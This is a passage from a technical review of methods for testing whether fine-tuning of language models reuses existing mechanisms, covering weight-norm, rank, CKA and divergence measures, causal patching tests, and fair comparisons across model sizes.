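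The 95% rule makes the target easier to reach for a model that already scores well on the task. A table in the same paper lists the 7B model at 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.7% after full fine-tuning. Its target is 95% of the latter, or 87.1%, which it passes without any fine-tuning. The 3B model starts at 76.0% and has to reach 82.7%, which required training 63 numbers. However, the paper's text gives the 7B model's starting score as 76%. The table takes its scores before and after full fine-tuning from an earlier study, so different prompts or scoring might explain the discrepancy.

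Dividing the improvement by the gain from full fine-tuning corrects for the larger model's higher starting score. The table below gives this ratio for the average score over six mathematics benchmarks, which full fine-tuning raised from 32.7 to 48.0 for the 3B model and from 40.3 to 55.2 for the 7B model.

| Trained numbers per matrix | 3B: total | Share of the gain | 7B: total | Share of the gain |
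|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1/16 | 16 | 29% | 13 | 66% |
| 1/4 | 63 | 47% | 49 | 62% |
| 1 | 252 | 80% | 196 | 87% |
| 2 | 504 | 88% | 392 | 95% |
| 32 | 8,064 | 82% | 6,272 | 91% |
| 512 | 129,024 | 93% | 100,352 | 96% |

The 7B model recovers more of its gain in every row, so the head start is not the whole explanation. But how many fewer numbers it needs depends almost entirely on the threshold. To recover 60% of the gain, the 3B model needs 252 numbers and the 7B model needs 13. For 90%, they need 129,024 and 392. For 80%, they need 252 and 196, which is one number per matrix in both models. The 7B total is lower there only because that model has 28 blocks and the 3B model has 36.

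Such large swings suggest that the scores are noisy. Neither model improves steadily as the number of trained parameters grows, and one of the six benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 questions, so a single question changes the average by about half a point.

Model families also differed, with Qwen models needing about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and caution that their results cover only mathematics.

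### Few numbers can still mean a large change

Training only a few parameters does not limit how far the weights move. A single parameter that scales a fixed direction can move the weights any distance along it. Restricting training to a random subspace often means the weights must move farther, because the subspace contains only a small part of the most useful direction.

In a model with D parameters, a random slice of d dimensions contains on average a fraction d/D of the squared length of any given direction. Under a linear approximation, an update within the slice must therefore be about √(D/d) times as long as the shortest update in the full space that changes one output by the same amount. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, D is about 355 million and d is 207, so the factor is about 1,300. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't take the shortest route either, and the approximation may break down over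 such distances, but the calculation shows that a low intrinsic dimension is compatible with a large weight change. Comparing weight changes across model sizes would require the norms of the updates as well as their dimensions.

Training very few parameters limits how much information fine-tuning can add. Twenty-six bytes hold 208 bits, far too few to spell out a method for solving word problems. The 7B model's improvement on GSM8K must therefore draw almost entirely on what the pretrained and instruction-tuned weights already contained. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already there and that training mainly changed the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. The limit on information is better evidence for the unlocking view than small weight changes are, because it doesn't depend on width, learning rate or the scale of the weights.

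This result is weaker evidence about model size. The 3B model also recovered 80% of its gain with 252 numbers, or about 500 bytes in BF16, so the same argument applies to it. The experiments show only that a small update is sufficient. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and may reach a similar score by learning something new. Causal tests are needed to find out which components the fully fine-tuned model relies on.

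## Which measurements can show that a mechanism was reused?

The claim that fine-tuning reused a mechanism is causal, so only a causal test, which intervenes on a model's components, can establish it directly. A weight norm can't establish it, even after corrections for width, learning rate and precision, because an update that strengthens what a matrix already does can have the same norm as one that adds something new.

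A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W with a spectral norm of 2 has a Frobenius norm of 64. One update multiplies W by 1.5, which keeps every singular direction and increases every singular value by 50%. Another adds a single new association. Whenever the input contains a certain direction v, the layer also adds a certain direction u to its output. This second update is a rank-one matrix, here with a spectral norm of 1.

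| Measure | Multiply W by 1.5 | Add one association |
|---|---|---|
| Relative spectral change | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative Frobenius change | 50% | 1.6% |
| Stable rank of the update | 1,024 | 1 |
| Overlap of the 32 strongest directions, before and after | 1 | About 0.97 or higher |
| Feature change, random input | 50% | 1.6% |
| Feature change, input along v | 50% | 100% |

The two updates have the same relative spectral change, but the relative Frobenius change is 32 times larger for the update that only scales the weights by 1.5 than for the one that adds a new association. The overlap of the strongest directions barely distinguishes them, because one new association can displace only about one direction in 32. If a normalization step came directly after this layer, it would cancel the factor of 1.5, so the 50% weight change would have no effect.

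Feature change doesn't show whether a mechanism was reused either. Later layers may already read the direction u, in which case the new association makes a new cue trigger an existing mechanism.

### Updates of the same size with different effects

The same problem occurs in real models. Altaf's *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* examines a 2025 claim by Wu and colleagues that post-training is superficial because the effective rank of the weights hardly changes. Effective rank is a soft count of the singular directions a matrix uses. Altaf added a random update with the same Frobenius norm as the developer's real post-training update to every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen3-0.6B, then tested the modified model on GSM8K.

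| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base plus random update, two draws | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% (one draw measured) |
| Base plus random directions with the real singular values | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Base plus real update | 64.5% | 0.13% |

The effective rank stays almost the same whether the update improves the model or ruins it. The third row is the most informative, because that update matches the real one in every norm and every measure of rank. Only its directions differ, and they decide whether the model still works. (DARE adds random noise too, but the updates in those tests were much smaller relative to the weights.)

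Altaf also ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then repeated it after swapping the labels in a random half of the pairs, which leaves no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the model trained on the original labels preferred the better answer 65% of the time, and the model trained on the partly swapped labels did so 51% of the time. Yet the two updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank, at 0.053 and 0.055 of the maximum.

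The 16 strongest output directions of the two updates were also similar, with an overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.28 for two proper runs with different seeds and 0.02–0.04 for random directions. Some overlap is expected because the real run also included the half of the control's pairs that kept their correct labels. Still, neither the shape nor the main directions of the update showed whether the model had learned the preferences.

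*Not How Many, But Which* varies the location of an update. It trains LoRA adapters with the matrix A frozen and only a small subset of B's entries trainable. It selects those entries either at random or because their gradients point consistently in one direction across about 50 examples. With GRPO and 10,000 trainable entries, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9.5% to 64.2% when the entries were selected by gradient, but only to 9.8% when they were random. For the 7B model with 50,000 trainable entries, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 85.2% with gradient-selected entries and to 79.6% with random ones.

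Random placement moved the weights by a similar amount but hardly changed the models' 25 most likely next words. Individual chosen entries moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones, but that difference seems too small to explain a gain of 55 points, compared with 0.3 for random placement.

The result is specific to reinforcement learning. GRPO gradients from successive steps were nearly perpendicular, so most entries kept changing without making progress. In supervised training, gradients mostly pointed in similar directions from step to step, and random placement worked almost as well as informed placement. Random placement raised the 1.5B model's average over seven benchmarks from 53.0% to 61.6%, and informed placement raised it to 61.9%.

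### What each measure supports

The table ranks the measures from weakest to strongest as evidence of reuse. A prime marks the fine-tuned model, h is a feature vector, p is the predicted distribution over next words, and the columns of Uₖ are the k strongest singular directions of a weight matrix.

| Measure | Formula | Bias when comparing sizes | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖ | The Frobenius version can fall with width at equal feature change | The weights moved this far |
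| Subspace overlap | ‖UₖᵀUₖ′‖² / k, Frobenius norm | Chance level, k/n, falls with width | The strongest directions of the matrix survived |
| Relative feature change | ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖ | A few very large activations can dominate ‖h‖ | Features moved this far on this text |
| Feature similarity (CKA) | See below | Too few samples for the width inflate it | The model still groups inputs in a similar way |
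| Output divergence | Σ p′ log(p′/p) | A stronger starting model has less to change | Predictions changed this much on this text |
| Causal test | Accuracy with only the old components, divided by full accuracy | A stronger start raises the score | These components do the work on this task |

Output divergence ranks above feature change because it measures behaviour, although it gives less information about what happens inside the model. Only the measurement in the last row identifies the parts that produce the behaviour.

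### Do the strongest directions survive?

The Spectral Stability Index of Turkoglu and colleagues measures how much the subspaces spanned by a matrix's 32 strongest singular directions overlap before and after fine-tuning. It averages the overlap for input directions and the overlap for output directions. A value of 1 means that both subspaces are unchanged, though individual directions may have rotated within them.

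In a model of width n, two random 32-dimensional subspaces overlap by 32/n on average, which is 0.25 at width 128, 0.03 at width 1,024 and 0.008 at width 4,096. Fixing the number of dimensions, k, therefore slightly favors narrow models, the opposite of the bias in relative Frobenius change. When Turkoglu and colleagues made k proportional to width, the index fell by an average of 0.027 across five satellite-data models and by 0.52 for another model, which was only 128 wide.

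Fine-tuning DINOv3, an image model, to label the regions of photographs moved the weights by about 2% and gave an index of 0.998 in the attention matrices. Across the benchmarks for satellite-data models, the index averaged about 0.54. On one of those benchmarks, where the weights moved a lot, the index in the attention matrices averaged 0.39 after fine-tuning and 0.67 after random updates of the same norm.

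Their controls show why a high index can't establish reuse. Presto, the 128-wide model, kept a high index at low learning rates because it had hardly learned the task, and its accuracy was best where the index was lowest. An encoder pretrained on radar images and fine-tuned on optical ones preserved more of its pretrained structure than the matching optical encoder, but it scored 40.7 while the optical encoder scored 63.6. An optical encoder fine-tuned on radar data matched the radar encoder's score of 54.1, although the index in its early and middle blocks had fallen to about 0.10.

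One of their comparisons comes closer to a test of reuse. Singular-value fine-tuning freezes the singular directions and trains only their strengths. This is like the scaling by 1.5 in the constructed pair, except that each direction gets its own factor. With DINOv3 on the photographs, it scored 81.4, against 77.5 for full fine-tuning, so reweighting the old directions was enough. On a crop-classification task with satellite data, it averaged 65.9%, against 83.9% for full fine-tuning. These results show what reweighting can achieve, but not that ordinary fine-tuning relies on it when it can also change the directions.

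These diagnostics need more testing before anyone relies on them for language models. The image and satellite models differ in pretraining data and method, and Turkoglu and colleagues leave controlled variation of model capacity to future work. They found a correlation of 0.92 between the index and how well features keep their similarities, but with only five models, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to nearly 1.

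### Features on real text

Relative feature change, computed at each layer and token of real text, avoids most of the problems with weight norms because it counts weight changes only to the extent that they alter the features on that text.

Dividing by the length of the original vector can still mislead, because many language models have a few feature entries hundreds of times larger than the rest, especially at the first token. Suppose a vector has 4,095 entries of size 1 and one of size 1,000, and fine-tuning moves each ordinary entry by 0.3. The change has length 19 and the vector has length 1,002, so the relative feature change is 1.9%. Without the large entry, it would be 30%. If another model's largest entry were 200, the same change would be 9%. A larger model with larger outliers would seem to change less for this reason alone. Dividing each entry by its typical spread across tokens,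 or leaving out the outliers and the first token, largely removes the problem.

A feature change may also consist partly of a constant offset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference between fine-tuned and original features at each of the first five tokens, over 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. These averages reveal the topic of that data. For a 1B-parameter Gemma model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". The analysis covers 33 narrowly fine-tuned models of 1B to 32B parameters.

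Removing the offset made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on other text. Such an offset can push every answer towards a topic while the rest of the computation stays much the same, so researchers should report it separately from the remaining feature change. The offset may matter less after broad instruction tuning, since mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed it.

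Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities instead of the vectors themselves. For each model, it computes a table of how similar every pair of inputs is, then measures how closely the two tables agree. If X and Y hold the centred features of the two models, with one row per input, linear CKA is

**‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),**

with all norms Frobenius norms. It is 1 when Y is a rescaled or rotated copy of X. Multiplying a layer's output by 1.5 therefore leaves its CKA at 1.

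CKA needs many inputs relative to the width, because for two sets of unrelated random features with n entries and N inputs, it gives about n/(n + N) instead of zero. The table uses N = 1,000.

| Width | CKA of unrelated random features |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.51 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 |
| 16,384 | 0.94 |

Someone who used 1,000 inputs at every model size might conclude that the widest model had kept its features even if none had survived. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows this inflation on random data and finds that a debiased version removes it. The inflation should be smaller for real features, which usually vary in far fewer directions than their width allows. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the bias grows with the number of these directions,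 called the intrinsic dimension.

The correction is imperfect because CKA has no unbiased estimator, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance*. They propose a related distance that has one.

### Predictions before and after

Output divergence compares a model's predictions on the same text before and after fine-tuning. It is unaffected by internal changes that leave the predictions the same, such as a rescaling that cancels out, so it is the right measure for the claim that a larger model's behaviour changes less.

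*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* estimates the divergence between two models from the probabilities that each assigns to 10,000 whole texts. The estimate is half the average squared difference between the models' centred log-probabilities. Compressing models to 8-bit weights gave a median divergence of 0.44 bits per byte, slightly above the 0.40 for fine-tuning a different set of models, though nobody would say that compression builds new mechanisms.

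The same work shows that changes in a model's predictions are only loosely related to changes in its weights. Late in the pretraining of the Pythia models, the squared distance the weights had moved grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, but the divergence in predictions grew only as the 0.15 power of the steps at 410M parameters and the 0.33 power at 6.9B. Ten times as many steps would therefore multiply the divergence by about 1.4 in the smaller model and 2.1 in the larger one.

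Differences in starting performance are the main source of bias when comparing models of different sizes. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct next word to 0.8 in two models, from 0.2 in the small one and 0.6 in the large one. If all incorrect words are treated as one outcome, the divergence is 1.2 bits for the small model and 0.13 for the large one. The large model's predictions changed less, but only because they started closer to the target. Either model could have improved using old components or new ones.

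The choice of text also matters. Altaf measured how well the versions of Qwen3-0.6B predicted Wikipedia articles. The real update, which produced a working assistant, raised the average loss by 1.02 nats, while the random update that destroyed the model's arithmetic raised it by only 0.60.

### Causal tests, step by step

A causal test of reuse needs a task that the base model can already do at least partly, and components small enough to disable one at a time, such as attention heads. Researchers can then test for reuse in five steps.

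1. Find the components that do the work in the base model. Run the model on a prompt and on an altered version with a different answer, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and record how far the answer moves. This is activation patching.
2. Keep only those components active in the fine-tuned model. Replace the output of each of the others with its average over many prompts, so that it carries no information about the current one. If accuracy stays high, the old components are sufficient.
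3. Disable the old components in the fine-tuned model and leave the rest active. If accuracy collapses, the model needs them.
4. Check that each component carries the same information in both models. A head could stay important but take on a different job.
5. Copy activations or weights from one model into the other to locate what fine-tuning improved.

The box-tracking experiment by Prakash and colleagues is an early example on a full-sized language model. They found 90 candidate heads by patching on 300 prompts, then dropped those that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance. The remaining 72 heads, mentioned earlier, form four groups. The first group collects information where the box's label first appears. The second picks it up where the question repeats the label, and the third carries it to the end of the prompt. The fourth uses it to find the right object and copies the answer.

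For the fourth step, they built pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as the object's name or its place in the list, and worked out in advance what the model should answer if a head carried that information. The heads passed along the object's position in the list in the original Llama-7B and in all three fine-tuned versions. Copying head activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B improved its accuracy, which traced much of the gain from fine-tuning to better handling of position. The copying could only have worked if the models still represented position in compatible ways.

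This is strong evidence that the old mechanism survived, but it has two limits. First, the circuit contains only attention heads, and Prakash and colleagues left every feed-forward layer active, so the test could not detect new computation in those layers. Second, their faithfulness score, which divides the accuracy of the old heads alone by the full model's accuracy, includes accuracy the model had before fine-tuning. The arithmetic-tuned model scored 88%, as noted earlier, but fine-tuning had raised the full model's accuracy by 16 points and the old heads' accuracy by only 6. By that count, the old heads account for about three eighths of the improvement.

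The same feature biases comparisons across sizes. Suppose fine-tuning takes a small model from 20% to 80% on a task and a large one from 60% to 80%, and new components produce the entire gain in both. The old components alone still reach 20% and 60%, so the faithfulness scores are 0.25 and 0.75. The large model appears to reuse three times as much, although the old components contributed to neither gain. Dividing the old components' gain by the whole model's gain instead gives zero for both models.

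### Moving weights between models

Activation patching shows where information matters during a run, but a component may only be passing on what an earlier one computed. Sun and colleagues therefore moved weights as well. They copied one component's weights from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base version, kept the prompt fixed and measured

**recovery = (F(base with the copied part) − F(base)) / (F(tuned) − F(base)).**

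F measures how closely the model's internal state matches a direction that represents following the instruction. This direction is the average difference between the tuned model's features with and without the instruction. A parallel test copied the component's activation instead of its weights.

The two tests identified different components. For an instruction to answer in English capitals, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but transplanting them into the base model restored little of it. Transplanting the early neurons restored much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons hold much of what tuning added and that the heads gather and route the signal. A researcher using only the activation test could have attributed the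 change to the heads, when it lies largely elsewhere.

A high recovery score shows that a component's new weights help to produce the new behaviour. It doesn't show what the component did before, so the score alone can't distinguish a strengthened mechanism from a new one. To help distinguish them, researchers can also put the component's pretrained weights back into the tuned model. If the behaviour remains, the component's update was unnecessary for it. Combined with the earlier steps, this swap supports the following interpretations.

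| Disabling it in the tuned model | Restoring its pretrained weights there | Same role in the base model? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms the task | No effect | Yes | Reused unchanged |
| Harms the task | Harms the task | Yes | Reused and modified |
| Harms the task | No effect | No | Old component put to a new use by changes elsewhere |
| Harms the task | Harms the task | No | New or repurposed |
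| No effect | – | – | Not needed, or another component can take over |

These tests become harder to run as models grow. Using three consumer graphics cards, Sun and colleagues needed about 25 hours to test every neuron by exact weight swaps in the 3B model and 20 days in the 13B model. A gradient-based shortcut took less than half a minute, but its agreement with the exact method's top 1,000 neurons fell from 80% at 3B to 53% at 8B and 49% at 13B. If a study used the shortcut at every size, components could appear less stable in larger models simply because the approximation is worse there.

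### When causal tests mislead

Copying an activation from one run into another can put the model into a state it would never reach on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the main risks of patching, along with redundant circuits and explanations that hold only for a narrow set of prompts. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls that the real patch has to outperform, and both would suit tests of reuse. One copies activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens, and the other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit.

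A change in the list of components is weak evidence of a new mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits discovered on different groups of inputs can contain different components and still produce equivalent outputs. The success rates of swapping activations between groups and within a group differed by at most 0.004. If a single model yields several circuits for one mechanism, the lists from before and after fine-tuning can differ even when the model still solves the task the same way.

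A model can also come to depend less on a circuit with further training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows OLMo-2-1B on a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The circuit's necessity score, which reflects the damage done by disabling it, was 50–70% for most of pretraining but only 9–13% after a final stage of training on selected data. Other components may have taken over the circuit's work or become able to replace it, and a test of sufficiency alone could miss this. On several other tasks, the model performed near chance for most of pretraining, so disabling a circuit could do little measurable harm. Small models are more likely to perform near chance, which leaves fewer tasks for comparing them with large ones.

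Finally, reuse on one task is weak evidence of reuse on another. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models retrained to fill in masked words throughout a text instead of predicting the next word. The retrained models kept more of their old circuits on tasks that suit left-to-right reading, and shifted more computation to early layers on tasks that require the whole text at once. The extent of the change also differed between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models, which were pretrained and retrained differently.

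## How should a fair comparison across model sizes be run?

A fair comparison uses models that differ as little as possible except in size. Ideally they would differ only in width, but researchers would usually have to pretrain such a set themselves, at great expense. The alternative is a released family whose other differences are known.

### What Pythia holds fixed

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All sizes trained on the same text in the same order, for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, with a learning rate that fell to a tenth of its peak. The models differ in width, depth, number of attention heads and peak learning rate, though two pairs have the same depth.

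| | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,560 | 4,096 |
| Layers | 24 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| Heads | 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Entries per head | 64 | 128 | 80 | 128 |
| Peak pretraining rate | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Tokens per non-embedding parameter | 990 | 250 | 120 | 47 |

Even within a pair, the wider model was pretrained with a lower learning rate, which can change the size of its final weights and therefore its relative Frobenius change.

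The last row matters because longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to weight changes. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. The 410M Pythia model was trained on four times as many tokens per parameter as the 1.4B model, so it may be more sensitive to updates for that reason alone.

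A researcher can check this by repeating the comparison with the 410M checkpoint from step 36,000, which had seen about as many tokens per parameter as the finished 1.4B model, but its learning rate was still high. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem in their small models by running a complete learning-rate schedule for every token budget.

### One recipe, several learning rates

Each model size needs its own sweep of fine-tuning learning rates, because no formula reliably predicts the best one. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) trained networks from random weights with one learning rate for all layers. As the width n grew, the best rate fell much more slowly than the 1/n that theory predicts, often at about 1/√n. If fine-tuning behaves the same way, a researcher who applied the 1/n rule to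 a model four times as wide would use half its best rate, and the model would appear to change less.

The rest of the recipe should stay the same, including the loss and the batch size. Shiromani twice reran the published DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B from its original starting checkpoint. In both runs, the distance the weights moved was within 1% of the released model's, and the leverage was within 4%. A plain DPO recipe from the same checkpoint had about a fifth of the leverage at the same distance. Raising the batch size from 8 to 128 increased leverage about fourfold with the published loss and data, but made no difference with the plain loss on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Researchers therefore can't use a fixed factor to correct for different batch sizes afterwards.

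Every run should also save checkpoints at regular intervals, so that the researcher can compare two models at many points during fine-tuning instead of only at the end.

### Matching on steps, loss or divergence

The choice of points to compare can change the answer. The table shows two hypothetical runs, each at its best learning rate. Divergence is how much the predictions differ from the base model's, in bits per byte of text.

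| Step | Small: task loss | Small: divergence | Small: feature change | Large: task loss | Large: divergence | Large: feature change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 10% | 1.25 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 400 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 14% | 1.12 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 800 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 20% | 1.05 | 0.20 | 20% |

Matching on steps shows how much the same amount of training changes each model. At step 800, both have changed by 20%. Matching on task loss shows how much each model changes to reach the same performance. At a loss of 1.25, the large model has changed by 10% and the small one by 20%. Matching on divergence shows how much internal change accompanies the same change in predictions. At a divergence of 0.20 bits per byte, the large model has changed by 20% and the small one by 14%. Only the comparison at equal loss supports the claim that the larger model changes less.

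Runs matched on the amount of text can still differ in the number of steps, which can change the size of the update. Altaf's *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on about the same number of tokens of instructions and of Python code. The instruction update had a Frobenius norm of 10.4 and the code update 6.3. But the Python files were long, so the code run took only 680 steps, against 1,840 for instructions. A code run of 1,820 steps gave a norm of 10.1, close to that of the instruction update. Between the two code runs, the norm grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps, as it would if successive steps pointed in mostly unrelated directions.

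Comparing models at the same loss favours one that starts with a lower loss, so researchers should also compare them after each has made, say, 80% of its own total improvement. If the large model still shows less feature change at that point, its lower starting loss does not fully explain the difference.

Matching models on divergence can't show whether the larger model's predictions change less, because the researcher has made that change equal. Measuring divergence per byte allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* reports a median of 0.40 bits per byte, which suggests a realistic range of targets, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

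To compare the effect of a unit of weight change across model sizes, researchers have to measure it after each model's weights have moved the same distance. In Shiromani's supervised runs on the 0.5B model, leverage fell by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6 each time the distance doubled. Two identical models would therefore differ in leverage if they were measured at different distances.

### What to record for each matrix

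For every matrix at every saved checkpoint, the researcher should record:

- the relative Frobenius change and the relative spectral change;
- the stable rank of the update and of the pretrained matrix;
- the relative feature change on a fixed set of texts, the same for every model;
- the number format of the weights during training and in the saved file, and the share of entries that are exactly unchanged.

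The feature change has two sources, which Haas and colleagues separate. Let x be a layer's input before fine-tuning and x′ its input on the same text afterwards. The change in the layer's output is then exactly

**ΔW x′ + W(x′ − x).**

The first term comes from the layer's own update, and the second from changes in earlier layers. For the two-by-two matrices used at the start to define the measures, suppose earlier layers move the input from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1). The layer's own update contributes (0.3, 0.4) to the change in output, and the changed input contributes (0.3, 0). The original output had length 4, so the contributions are 12.5% and 7.5% of that length, and together they change the output by 18%. Without the split, a researcher might attribute the whole 18% to this layer's weights.

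Alignment can be computed from the same data. It is the length of ΔW x′ divided by the product of the update's spectral norm and the length of x′, so it equals 1 when the input lies along the update's strongest direction. Haas and colleagues measured it in Transformers of several widths trained from scratch. Alignment often fell during training but barely depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. They warn that a version based on the size of a typical entry, as in the exponents of Everett and colleagues, can change just because the update has spread over more directions.

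### Five controls

| Control | How to run it | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Random matrix | Compute the same rank measures on random numbers in a matrix of the same shape | Treating a difference in matrix shape as a difference in fine-tuning |
| Random update of equal norm | Add it to the pretrained weights and repeat the feature and output measurements | Treating a model's general sensitivity as an effect of what it learned |
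| Fine-tune on unrelated data | Use the same recipe on other text | Crediting the task with a change that any training would cause |
| Second seed | Repeat the run with a new seed and a new sample of data | Treating variation between runs as an effect of size |
| Relatedness check | Compute the cosine similarity between the two checkpoints' weights | Subtracting the wrong base model |

The random matrix is needed because its stable rank depends on its shape. For m rows and k columns, the stable rank is close to mk/(√m + √k)², which is 25% of the maximum for a square matrix but 53% for a 128-by-896 one. In Altaf's data, this fraction for random matrices, averaged over the whole model, is 0.342 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.373 for Qwen3-8B. The values for the real updates are 36% and 22% as large, respectively.

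Random updates can also help explain where an update's effect comes from. Shiromani kept the size of every entry in a real update and randomized only the signs. If the effect came mainly from large changes in sensitive places, the scrambled update would keep most of it. For most post-training updates, the scrambled version kept very little of the effect, so the effect came mainly from many entries changing in a coordinated way.

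Training on unrelated data shows how much of an update is generic. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, two instruction updates with different seeds had an overlap of 0.32 in their 16 strongest output directions. The overlap between an instruction update and a Wikipedia update was 0.22, compared with 0.04 for random directions. Much of what two instruction runs share is therefore not specific to instructions.

Each kind of measurement needs a second seed, because some vary less between seeds than others. Altaf's two DPO runs both had an update norm of 1.37, but one model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the other 74%.

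In the relatedness check, the seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models had cosine similarities of at least 0.99, compared with 0.20 to 0.60 for specialized code and mathematics models, which had trained much longer. A value near zero, as in the OLMo 2 mix-up described earlier, indicates that the model was compared with the wrong parent.

### Fitting an exponent

To estimate an exponent, the researcher plots the logarithm of the measure against the logarithm of width and fits a straight line. The slope is the observed exponent, which the researcher compares with the expected one.

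Suppose relative Frobenius change falls from 1.2% at width 1,024 to 0.6% at width 4,096. It halves as width quadruples, so the observed exponent is −0.5. Interpreting this exponent requires the stable ranks, which convert relative Frobenius change into relative spectral change through the norm identity.

| Stable rank of the update | Stable rank of the pretrained matrix | Relative spectral change | Interpretation |
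|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 4 → 4 | Proportional to n: 256 → 1,024 | 9.6% → 9.6% | The fall expected from equal feature change |
| Proportional to n: 4 → 16 | Proportional to n: 256 → 1,024 | 9.6% → 4.8% | A real halving |
| Constant: 4 → 4 | Proportional to √n: 256 → 512 | 9.6% → 6.8% | A real fall of 29% |

These interpretations assume that updates are equally well aligned with their inputs at both widths. Researchers can test this assumption with the recorded feature changes, and can use the measured stable ranks to tell which row applies.

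The slope's uncertainty can't be estimated from only two widths. Suppose the same researcher adds a model of width 2,048 and measures 0.90%, which is 6% above the line. The slope is still −0.5, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.12 to 0.12, so the data are consistent with both an exponent of −0.5 and no trend. Fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter, so the interval extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the slope, compared with about 2 in a large sample.

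A fourth model at width 8,192 would narrow the interval to ±0.13 if the scatter stayed at about 5%. With a scatter of 20%, the interval would be ±0.5, again too wide to distinguish −0.5 from zero.

Real data have the same problem. Altaf's relative Frobenius changes for the three SmolLM2 models were 8.1%, 7.6% and 6.2%, which give a fitted exponent of −0.22 with an interval from −0.72 to 0.28. That interval includes four of the expected exponents derived earlier under different assumptions about stable rank (−1/2, −1/4, 0 and +1/4). The interval doesn't include the uncertainty from differences in depth and training recipe.

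Using all eight Pythia models would help, but the wider ones also tend to be deeper, so the fit has to separate the effects of width and depth. With a scatter of 10%, the interval for the width exponent would be about ±0.25, just narrow enough to distinguish −0.5 from zero. More fine-tuning seeds at each size would average out the variation between runs, but not the peculiarities of the single pretrained checkpoint they all start from.

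### Auditing a published claim

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, mainly study whether the layers that change most in fine-tuning matter most for the task. They also report that "smaller models exhibit a substantially greater magnitude of representational change". The divergence between attention patterns before and after fine-tuning averaged about 7–10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0–1 in Llama-2-7B. They describe this as broadly consistent with earlier work suggesting that larger models have richer reusable features and need less modification.

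| Question for the claim | Answer here |
|---|---|
| Does the measure depend on width for arithmetic reasons? | Not directly, since it compares attention probabilities and not weights |
| Do the models differ only in size? | No, they come from different Llama generations |
| Did each size get its own best learning rate? | Both used 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the settings list no sweep |
| Did the runs match on steps, loss or divergence? | No, epochs and batch sizes differed |
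| Did both models train with FP32 weights? | Not stated, and unlikely for the 7B model |
| Do the controls cover the size comparison? | The random controls test which connections matter, not the effect of size |
| How many sizes support the trend? | The quoted ranges cover two models |
| Does the measure support the conclusion about reuse? | No, that requires a causal test |

The difference in generation could matter a great deal. Springer and colleagues put pretraining at 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama-2-7B and 15 trillion for the later Llama-3-8B. *TopoTuner* found twofold differences between families in the share of weights that changed, even among models of nearly equal size.

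The number of training steps doesn't explain the result. The listed dataset sizes, epochs and batch sizes imply that the 7B model took between 1.3 and 4 times as many steps as the 1B model on each of the six datasets. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the 7B model took about 2,475 steps and the 1B model about 619. At the same learning rate, the extra steps should have moved the 7B model's weights further.

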